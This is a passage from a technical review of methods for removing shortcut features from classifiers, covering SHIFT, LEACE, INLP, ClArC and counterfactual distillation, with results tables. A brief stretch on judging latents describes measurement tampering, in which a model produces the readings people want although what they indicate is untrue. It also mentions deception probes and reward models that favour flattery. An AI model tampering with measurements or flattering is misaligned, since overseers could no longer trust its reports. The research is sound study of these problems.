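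Another difficulty with such tests, seen in the earlier automated version, is that the cue a classifier relies on can depend on how it was trained. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that their biased probe relied mostly on profession, even though gender predicted the label just as well. For professors and nurses, its outputs matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. They therefore treated profession as the shortcut and removed that instead, so that the ablation had something to improve. Marks and colleagues' classifier on the same model had relied mostly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that the batch size used to train the probe affected how much it relied on each cue, and that a high learning rate made the outcome more variable. Changing such settings is a simple behavioural intervention, but a developer with only the biased data could not tell from accuracy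 whether it had worked.

### A repeat on three models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, returned to professors and nurses with a cheaper way of finding the relevant latents. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear classifier to the latents at one layer:

minimize over A: prediction loss(y, A · z) + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢ|

Here z is the list of latent activations, A holds one weight for each latent, and y is the profession. The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most weights towards zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and ablates those related to gender, much as in SHIFT. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two models Marks and colleagues had used and for the larger Gemma-2-9B.

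| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Simple probe on latents, irrelevant ones ablated | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Balanced training | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing by 21 points on the smallest model and 6 on the next, and trailed it by about one on the largest. The larger models still learned the shortcut, since ordinary training failed badly on them too. But with Gemma-2-9B, every remedy did about as well as training on balanced data, so the task no longer distinguishes the methods.

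The small differences in accuracy between CircuitLasso and SHIFT mean little. CircuitLasso leads by about one point across the three models, but reported results for SHIFT itself vary by almost as much. For SHIFT with retraining on Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues reported a profession accuracy of 94.2%, while Marks and colleagues had reported 95.0%. Yin and colleagues present their result as a gain in efficiency. CircuitLasso found the latents for Gemma-2-9B in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends interpreting them. Their comparison omits word deletion, and its only debiasing task is classifying professors and nurses, so it does not address the criticism of the original experiment.

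Deleting words from the input is unsuitable when a model needs the information they carry for other purposes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) examines whether researchers can reduce a language model's demographic stereotypes without impairing its ability to recognize demographic groups. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating selected latents reduced bias while preserving recognition. Selecting latents by their estimated effect on the output worked for stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, but selecting them by correlation worked better for biases about education. This is a more promising use for internal edits than Bias in Bios, because deleting names from the input would have stopped the model from recognizing demographics from them. But if the best way to select latents depends on the bias, developers need some measure of that bias to choose a method.

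### When the latents are as hard to judge as the outputs

SHIFT succeeded on biographies partly because a person can easily recognize a latent for female pronouns. Marks expected it to fail at a task he considers more important: distinguishing a classifier that identifies true statements from one that identifies statements intelligent people believe to be true. The two agree on easy questions but may disagree on questions beyond human ability, where people cannot supply the labels that would show which is right.

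Marks thought that people should still be able to find the important latents if the autoencoders capture the relevant computation, which he considered an optimistic assumption. But people would struggle to tell a latent for "true" from a latent for "true according to smart humans". They interpret latents by looking at the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote, and these may be the same for both latents on every example that people can check. Telling two classifiers apart would then require telling two latents apart, which is just as hard. Marks hoped that studying how a latent interacts with others in the network would help, because latents with the same activations could still play different roles.

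He was more optimistic about measurement tampering, where a model produces the readings people want even though what those readings are supposed to indicate isn't true. For example, a classifier meant to report whether a vault is secure might be trained only on cases in which the camera images were accurate. If it had learned to predict what the cameras would show, it would depend on latents about cameras for every input. A person could find that suspicious without knowing whether any particular vault was secure, so judging the latents is easier here than judging the outputs.

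The critics of the Bias in Bios experiment suggest similar tests, using SHIFT to improve probes that detect deception or to remove irrelevant features from reward models. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and can end up favouring flattery. In each case, the critics would compare SHIFT with simpler methods such as word deletion and linear probes.

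## Whether a spurious feature can be removed cleanly

Ablating a shortcut helps only if the network stores it separately from the core feature. SHIFT looks for that separation among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Linear concept removal, an older and simpler approach, assumes that a concept such as gender or a water background corresponds to one or a few directions in activation space. Researchers estimate such a direction from labelled examples and then project every activation away from it. If d is the estimated direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

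h′ = h − (h·d)d

The product h·d measures how far the activation extends along d. Subtracting that part leaves every perpendicular direction as it was.

### What the methods guarantee

One way to estimate d is to train a linear probe for the concept and use its weights. Projecting out d once is often not enough, because a new probe can still detect the concept in the remaining directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe after each projection, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. On word vectors, a linear classifier could initially distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classification accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

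Each round of INLP also deletes a dimension that may carry other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two classes' average activations, eliminated gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less.

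Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why the averages matter. They prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal in a single step:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W whitens the activations, P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. This edit changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that equalize the averages. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, whereas INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common practice of deleting a single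 "steering" direction from a language model is a special case of LEACE for activations that are already centred and whitened.

LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit, and only against linear classifiers. LEACE makes the smallest edit that hides the concept, but if the concept is correlated with the core feature, even that edit can remove much of the core feature.

### Two cues in two dimensions

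Suppose that an activation has only two parts:

h = c·u + s·v

Suppose a network represents an image as c·u + s·v. The core feature c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the spurious feature s is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The network then stores the two features about as separately as possible. Removing the v component would leave c·u, which identifies the type of bird perfectly.

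The difficulty is finding v. If c = s in every training picture, the only activations are u + v and −(u + v). The difference between the averages for water and land then points along u + v, and so does a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights. Projecting that direction away leaves

h′ = (c − s)/2 · (u − v)

This is zero whenever the cues agree, so all the training pictures end up with the same activation and a classifier can't learn anything from them. The activation still indicates the bird's type only in pictures where the cues disagree, and the developer has no such pictures.

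A few exceptions do not solve the problem. In the round-number version of Waterbirds, the cues agree in 95% of the pictures and the difference between the averages points along 0.9u + v. Working through the LEACE formula gives h′ = (c − 0.9s)·u, which has these values:

| Group | Training pictures | Position along u before | Position along u after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | +1 | +0.1 |
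| Waterbird on land | 25 | +1 | +1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | −1 | −0.1 |

The average is now zero for both backgrounds, as the guarantee requires. But the edit has weakened the core feature, and the common pictures now lie so close to the boundary between the classes that a little noise would put many of them on the wrong side. The shortcut also remains, since the background can still be read among birds of the same kind. A waterbird is at 0.1 on water and at 1.9 on land.

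Pairs of pictures that differ only in s reveal v. For any bird, subtracting its activation on land from its activation on water gives 2v, and removing v leaves c·u. Someone who can make such pairs can also train the network to give the same answer to both pictures, which doesn't require locating anything inside it.

### Collateral damage in trained networks

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that INLP, then a popular method, could harm a network that did not rely on the spurious feature. The proof assumes favourable conditions, in which the core and spurious features occupy separate dimensions and the spurious dimensions alone predict the concept perfectly. A probe trained to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin still gives weight to the core feature if that feature helps with the examples nearest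 the boundary. Projecting away the probe's direction then mixes the two features or deletes part of the core one.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with only one value of the concept, so that the classifiers did not use it. Removing the concept should have left them unchanged. On an artificial text task, repeated INLP reduced accuracy to 50%, which is random guessing, and accuracy fell faster when the concept and the label were more strongly correlated. On MNLI, with negation words as the concept, every classifier ended up guessing randomly unless the correlation was zero.

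Stopping early did not help. In the artificial task, with the concept matching the label 80% of the time, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to drop. The original classifier had been less sensitive to the concept, so the edit had introduced the dependence it was supposed to remove.

These results are specific to probe-based methods, and LEACE avoids INLP's dozens of deletions. But LEACE relies on the same correlated data, and damage like that in the bird example appears in medical images too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the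 others. The purpose of removing the concept was to keep patients' treatment private, but chest tubes are also a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers.

They compared LEACE with their own variant, which equalizes the averages separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| What a classifier predicts from the activations | Unedited | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
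|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

As in the bird example, LEACE did the most harm where the concept and the label followed their usual correlation. The linear classifier's AUC for telling a pneumothorax with a tube from a healthy lung without one fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for a pneumothorax without a tube. He et al. prove that if task and concept are correlated, a linear edit that equalizes the overall average representations with and without the concept must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable within at least one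 class.

The within-diagnosis variant avoids most of the loss because it targets the difference that remains when the diagnosis is held fixed, which in the bird example is v. It needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube and enough patients with each combination. Only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax were available for each fit. A developer with those labels could also refit the last layer on balanced groups. The variant had little or no advantage over LEACE when task and concept were only weakly related, as in most of the 85 pairs of portrait attributes that He and colleagues also tested.

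Collateral damage also misleads researchers about how a network works. They often remove a concept and take any drop in performance as evidence that the network was using it, but by that test, Kumar and colleagues' classifiers that did not use the concept would have seemed to use it. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. If LEACE's smaller edit is the better guide, researchers using only INLP would have picked the wrong layer.

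### Removing a stereotype and keeping the facts

An edit can be designed to protect the core feature. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement to LEACE, that the covariance between the activations and the task label stay the same. Its method, SPLICE, cannot satisfy both requirements when the task and the concept covary with the activations along the same direction, as they do in the bird example when c = s.

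Another limit of SPLICE is that it helps only if the last layer is left alone or refitted with a penalty on its weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after a linear classifier is refitted without such a penalty. In the bird example with 95% agreement, SPLICE and LEACE both leave c − 0.9s, but along different directions and on different scales.

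Refitting a language model is often impractical, so the choice of projection matters. One experiment measured how strongly Llama models' preference for "he" over "she" followed stereotypes about a profession (a plumber is probably a man) and facts about the word (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before any edit, by 0.88 after LEACE and by 0.82 after SPLICE. For the factual score, the multiplier fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27, so a projection that preserves a covariance can still change the model's behaviour.

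Shan and Mueller looked for the same separation with sparse autoencoders. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names or professions and had it assign a race, gender or level of education to each. They counted recognizing the likely race or gender behind a name as knowledge. For professions, they measured how far the model's race or gender answers departed from an even split, and how far its education answers departed from US labour statistics. They then ablated 100 latents per layer.

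For race, the best result came from ablating the latents that most affected which race the model assigned to a name. This reduced the racial skew across professions by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. For gender, the skew fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose slightly. In a separate test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Ablating the latents that most affected which gender the model assigned to a profession raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on sentences that contradict a stereotype.

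Other results from the same experiments were much less clean:

- The average concealed opposite changes. The racial skew fell for engineers and developers but grew for janitors and carpenters.
- Selecting latents by their effect on the output increased the skew for education by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for most professions. Selecting them by correlation reduced it by 30.7%.
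- When the model had to write the label before the name or profession instead of after it, every race edit made the skew worse and reduced accuracy on names.

The reversed format is itself a small distribution shift, so the success with race may depend on the form of the prompt.

### Conditions for a clean edit

Removing a spurious feature cleanly requires the network to represent the core feature and the spurious one along sufficiently different directions, u and v. If the cosine between them is 0.8, projecting away v shortens the core feature's contribution to 60% of its length. A projection that preserves u can restore the length, but it amplifies any noise by the same factor of about 1.67. If the directions coincide, no linear edit can separate the features.

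The developer also needs a way to identify the shortcut's direction. They can use examples in which the two features vary independently, either pairs or examples of every combination. When the available examples contain no such variation, SHIFT relies instead on trustworthy labels for internal features. Labelling can be difficult. Several of the latents behind Shan and Mueller's best results for race and gender responded to dates, programming syntax or technical terms, and a person asked to pick out latents for race would probably have passed over them.

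Even an accurate label for a latent may not predict what ablating it will do. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects than latents involved in copying or applying a rule, but their effects still usually varied along several directions. A developer who checks an ablation on a handful of prompts could therefore miss what it does in other contexts.

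Finally, the shortcut must have no other route to the output. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) found that after INLP, nonlinear classifiers could still identify the gender associations of word vectors with 94% accuracy. The paper's own method, which projects along the gradients of a nonlinear probe, lowered that to 70%, still well above chance. These nonlinear traces matter less when the edit comes just before a linear last layer, which cannot use them, than when it comes in the middle of a network, where many later nonlinear layers can.

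Later layers may also recover the concept from parts of the network that the edit missed. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn. They fit each edit to activations that already reflect the earlier edits, because edits fitted separately to the original network may not erase the concept when combined. They leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

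## Correcting image classifiers with explanations

A person can often point to the shortcut in an image, such as a watermark or a hospital's stamp, and several methods for correcting image classifiers make use of this. Developers obtain an explanation of what the classifier relies on, have someone judge whether it is relevant, and change the classifier accordingly. Some explanations describe an internal part of the network. Others describe only how the output responds to changes in the input, so a method can use explanations and still be behavioural.

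### Penalizing sensitivity to irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to ignore regions that someone had marked as irrelevant. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for each training example was

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

The cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, x_d is pixel d, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A_d is 1 for pixels marked irrelevant and 0 for all others. The derivative measures how much a small change in a pixel would change the prediction, and taken over all pixels, these derivatives form the simplest kind of attribution map. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

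They first tried this on tiny artificial images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the training set, made the network use the top row instead. Marking 50 images was enough if every training batch included some of them.

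In another test, each handwritten digit had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way was 55% accurate on the test images, compared with 96% when there were no patches. Adding the penalty solved the problem. The masks supply information that the data lack, as group labels do for Group DRO. The method is behavioural, since the derivative only relates outputs to inputs.

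Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether training with masks works by correcting the attribution maps. They began by assuming that models that generalize well have maps that highlight the relevant anatomy. Besides ordinary training, they compared five methods:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region in every training image.
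- Activation matching penalizes differences between the activations for an image and for its shuffled version.
- Adversarial matching trains the network so that a second network cannot tell those activations apart.
- GradMask penalizes the effect of irrelevant pixels on the difference between the two class outputs.
- Right for the Right Reasons uses the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In the training data, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and the test data reversed this split. The mask excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

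The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the area in both the attribution map and the mask, divided by the area in either, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
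| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods improved generalization, but the improvement did not reliably come from correcting the maps. For pneumonia, the method with the best AUC had the worst overlap. For the enlarged heart, activation matching and GradMask improved both measures, but masked training had the highest AUC with only a small gain in overlap. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between AUC and overlap in the X-rays, though they found one in an artificial task that involved counting crosses in images where a box in a corner revealed the answer.

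The gains also depended on the shift. When the shortcut was unrelated to disease in all the data, activation matching did worse than ordinary training, with an AUC of 0.63 rather than 0.93 for the enlarged heart and 0.60 rather than 0.76 for pneumonia. When the correlation was reversed in the test data, it was also reversed in the validation data, so the researchers chose settings using information from after the shift.

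Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a filter from patterns inside the mask and still respond to similar patterns outside it. Shortcuts can also lie inside the mask, where none of these methods would remove them. The study used small samples and large shifts, so its result may not hold everywhere. Even so, it means that a map highlighting the lungs is weak evidence that a classifier will work at another hospital.

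### A stronger penalty

The penalty of Ross and colleagues can be zero even when a classifier depends entirely on a watermark, which may explain its poor results on the X-rays. Suppose the classifier's output is constant for faint watermarks, jumps at medium opacity, and is constant again for bold ones. The derivative, and therefore the penalty, is then zero for every image whose watermark is clearly faint or clearly bold.

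Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalize the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the training image:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, f is the network, and ξ is a change to the irrelevant pixels of size less than ε. If the gradient stays below δ over that whole range, no such change can alter the output by more than about δε. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so the method estimates it by random sampling, searches for it with an optimizer, or calculates an upper bound. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the upper-bound version. The "earlier combination" is the original penalty plus a limit on how much the output can change.

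| Dataset | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Earlier combination | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patches | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

The three penalties used the same masks, so the differences between them come from how they measure sensitivity, not from extra labels. The gain over ordinary training depends on the masks, but Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough. They did not compare their method with Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

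Their results are more favourable to attribution penalties than those of Viviano and colleagues, perhaps because the shortcuts they studied occupy definite regions of the image. But here too, better internal measurements did not always come with better generalization. On the skin lesions, the original penalty made the gradients in the irrelevant regions far more stable than any other method did, yet its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of every version of the new one. Ghitu and colleagues explain that the original penalty had also made the network insensitive to the relevant regions.

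### Correcting a direction in the activations

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) methods act on a direction v in the activations at one layer. Researchers estimate v by comparing examples with and without the shortcut, usually within a single class so that the core feature does not affect the comparison.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v(v · (h − z))

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of examples without the shortcut. This resembles the projections described earlier, except that it sets the component along v to its usual value for clean examples instead of zero. Developers can then retrain the later layers. Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and trains the network further with an added penalty:

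loss = cross-entropy + λ · (∇_h f · v)²

The penalty is large when moving the activation along v would change the output. This applies Ross and colleagues' idea to an internal direction, so nobody has to draw masks, and it can handle shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as a colour cast. However, both ClArC methods need labels for the shortcut and at least one class that contains examples with and without it. Like the projections in the previous section, both can also damage the core feature.

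### Removing background components from CLIP

SITH, a method from March 2026, finds the parts to remove without any images. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues applied it to the image half of CLIP. They examined its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the picture. The weight matrix that determines what information a head passes on can be written as a sum:

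W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term converts an input direction uᵢ into an output direction vᵢ with strength σᵢ. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the researchers could describe each vᵢ as a combination of a few phrases from a dictionary of concepts. The phrases for one direction included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The researchers used a language model to pick out the descriptions that concerned backgrounds, then set the strengths of those terms to zero.

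They tested the edited network on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset:

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random terms removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random terms did not help, so the gain depends on choosing the right ones. Removing whole heads also gave most of the gain, with the heads chosen by an earlier method, TextSpan, which uses CLIP's activations on a large set of images. SITH had less effect when Gentile and colleagues used it to stop CLIP from retrieving unsafe content. The share of unsafe text queries that returned the safe counterpart in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

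SITH needs no group labels, but someone has to know that the background is the shortcut. *A²* (2026) describes two methods that use similar knowledge without examining the weights. RoboShot uses a language model to describe spurious and helpful features, then weakens the spurious ones and strengthens the helpful ones in CLIP's image vectors. TIE shifts those vectors away from a spurious direction. The Waterbirds comparison includes neither method, so it does not show whether editing the weights works better than adjusting the image vectors.

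### Making pictures that break the correlation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects a classifier by adding new training pictures. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it as a way for an expert to detect and remove shortcuts. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each picture, generate a counterfactual, a slightly altered version that the classifier assigns to the other class.
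2. Have a teacher, such as a human expert, judge whether the altered picture really belongs to the other class.
3. If it does not, add it to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a classifier uses the boldness of a watermark to tell smiling from unsmiling people. Given an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the generator may make the watermark bolder and leave the face unchanged. The classifier now predicts "smiling", but the teacher can see that the person isn't smiling. The training data then gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the kind of example it lacked.

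Unlike Group DRO and last-layer retraining, CFKD works even when the shortcut and the label agree in every available example. The teacher must recognize the class but does not need to know the shortcut in advance. CFKD is also behavioural, although the generator used in recent work follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier.

### A comparison with very little data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and both ClArC methods with Group DRO and last-layer retraining. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and biased. Each dataset has two classes and one shortcut:

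- In Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the shortcut is the boldness of a watermark on a portrait.
- In Blond, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in images of tissue from two hospitals, and the shortcut is the hospital's typical colour cast.
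- In Follicles, the task is to tell early from growing ovarian follicles by their layers of cells, and the shortcut is size.

They built two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was split 98% to 2% in one class and evenly in the other. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They used all 1,507 Follicles images and kept the dataset's natural imbalance.

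Every method started from the same network, which had no pretraining. All but CFKD received the true group labels. The table gives average group accuracy (the mean over the four groups), then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
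| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
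| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

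CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead was largest on symmetric Squares, where it gained more than 43 points and last-layer retraining gained one. On asymmetric Camelyon17, last-layer retraining did best. CFKD did not improve average group accuracy there, and its worst-group accuracy fell by about six points. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason because they had no training in pathology and could not tell whether the generated tissue images were realistic.

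Small differences in the table are unreliable, because two validation images per rare group are too few to choose settings well. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true group labels but 86.8% with automatically generated labels that were almost identical. On Follicles, P-ClArC would have scored 81.1% instead of 76.6% with another way of estimating the shortcut's direction, but the worse one did better on the validation images. The differences between last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and Group DRO on asymmetric Camelyon17 are small enough to count as a tie.

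### What each method had to work with

The methods differed in the information they received as well as in what they did with it.

| Method | Part of the network it changes | Information beyond class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer | Group labels, with 32 images for fitting (372 for Follicles) |
| Group DRO | All layers | Group labels for all images |
| P-ClArC | Activations at one layer, then later layers | Group labels for all images |
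| RR-ClArC | The network, through further training | Group labels for all images |
| CFKD | Last layer | An unbiased teacher's verdict on four new pictures per image |

Last-layer retraining was at a particular disadvantage because it works better with balanced pictures that are new to the network. Delzer and Bender instead used pictures from the training set, so that all the methods would start from the same data and the same network. The network usually classified all 32 pictures correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and training changed little. Delzer and Bender also continued to train the existing last layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had fitted a new one with a penalty on its weights.

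With more data, last-layer retraining can come close to CFKD. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, of which the network initially got only 81.6% right, and last-layer retraining came within about a point of CFKD. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) likewise found last-layer retraining consistently competitive, sometimes ahead of methods that use group labels throughout training, though it was still limited by features that were already entangled before the last layer.

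CFKD had the opposite advantage. A human expert would be too slow for experiments of this size, so its teacher was a second network, trained for the same task on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead of correcting the biased one. It is a reasonable substitute for an expert, but using it assumes that the expert could accurately classify about 4,000 generated pictures. CFKD also used the teacher to choose settings, selecting the version whose counterfactuals the teacher accepted most often, so it didn't have to rely on two validation images per rare group.

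In this study, CFKD also retrained only the last layer, so it used the same earlier-layer features as last-layer retraining. Its 42-point lead over that method on symmetric Squares must therefore come from the training pictures and the teacher's judgments of them, and to a lesser extent from details of the fitting. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that biased networks often still learn the core feature. Last-layer retraining lacked enough new examples in which the core feature and the shortcut pointed to different classes.

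*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports controls that help separate the contributions of the pictures and the labels. On Squares with a weaker correlation, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, while a human teacher improved it. Adding pictures from the same generative model without using the classifier to steer them gained about 4 points on symmetric Squares, 12 on symmetric Smiling, and nothing on the other three datasets. The kind of explanation also mattered, since CFKD gained nothing on symmetric Squares with either of two older counterfactual generators.

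CFKD therefore needs both accurate verdicts and counterfactuals that expose the shortcut. But none of the controls tests a teacher who labels images chosen without the classifier's help. If an expert labelled 4,000 more images drawn from the same source as symmetric Squares and recorded their backgrounds, about 40 would fall into each rare group, five times as many as last-layer retraining had. That expert would have to know the shortcut, which CFKD's teacher does not need to, and the approach would fail if the correlation were perfect. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of CFKD's gain comes from explaining the classifier and how much from thousands of extra judgements.

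The 2026 study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender was the lead author of the paper that introduced the method, and both he and Delzer worked on the 2025 paper. The 2025 and 2026 papers report identical scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the five datasets they share. Their scores for last-layer retraining differ by 4 to 9 points on four of the five, with the later score sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On symmetric Blond, the earlier score of 77.5% would have put last-layer retraining within two points of CFKD.

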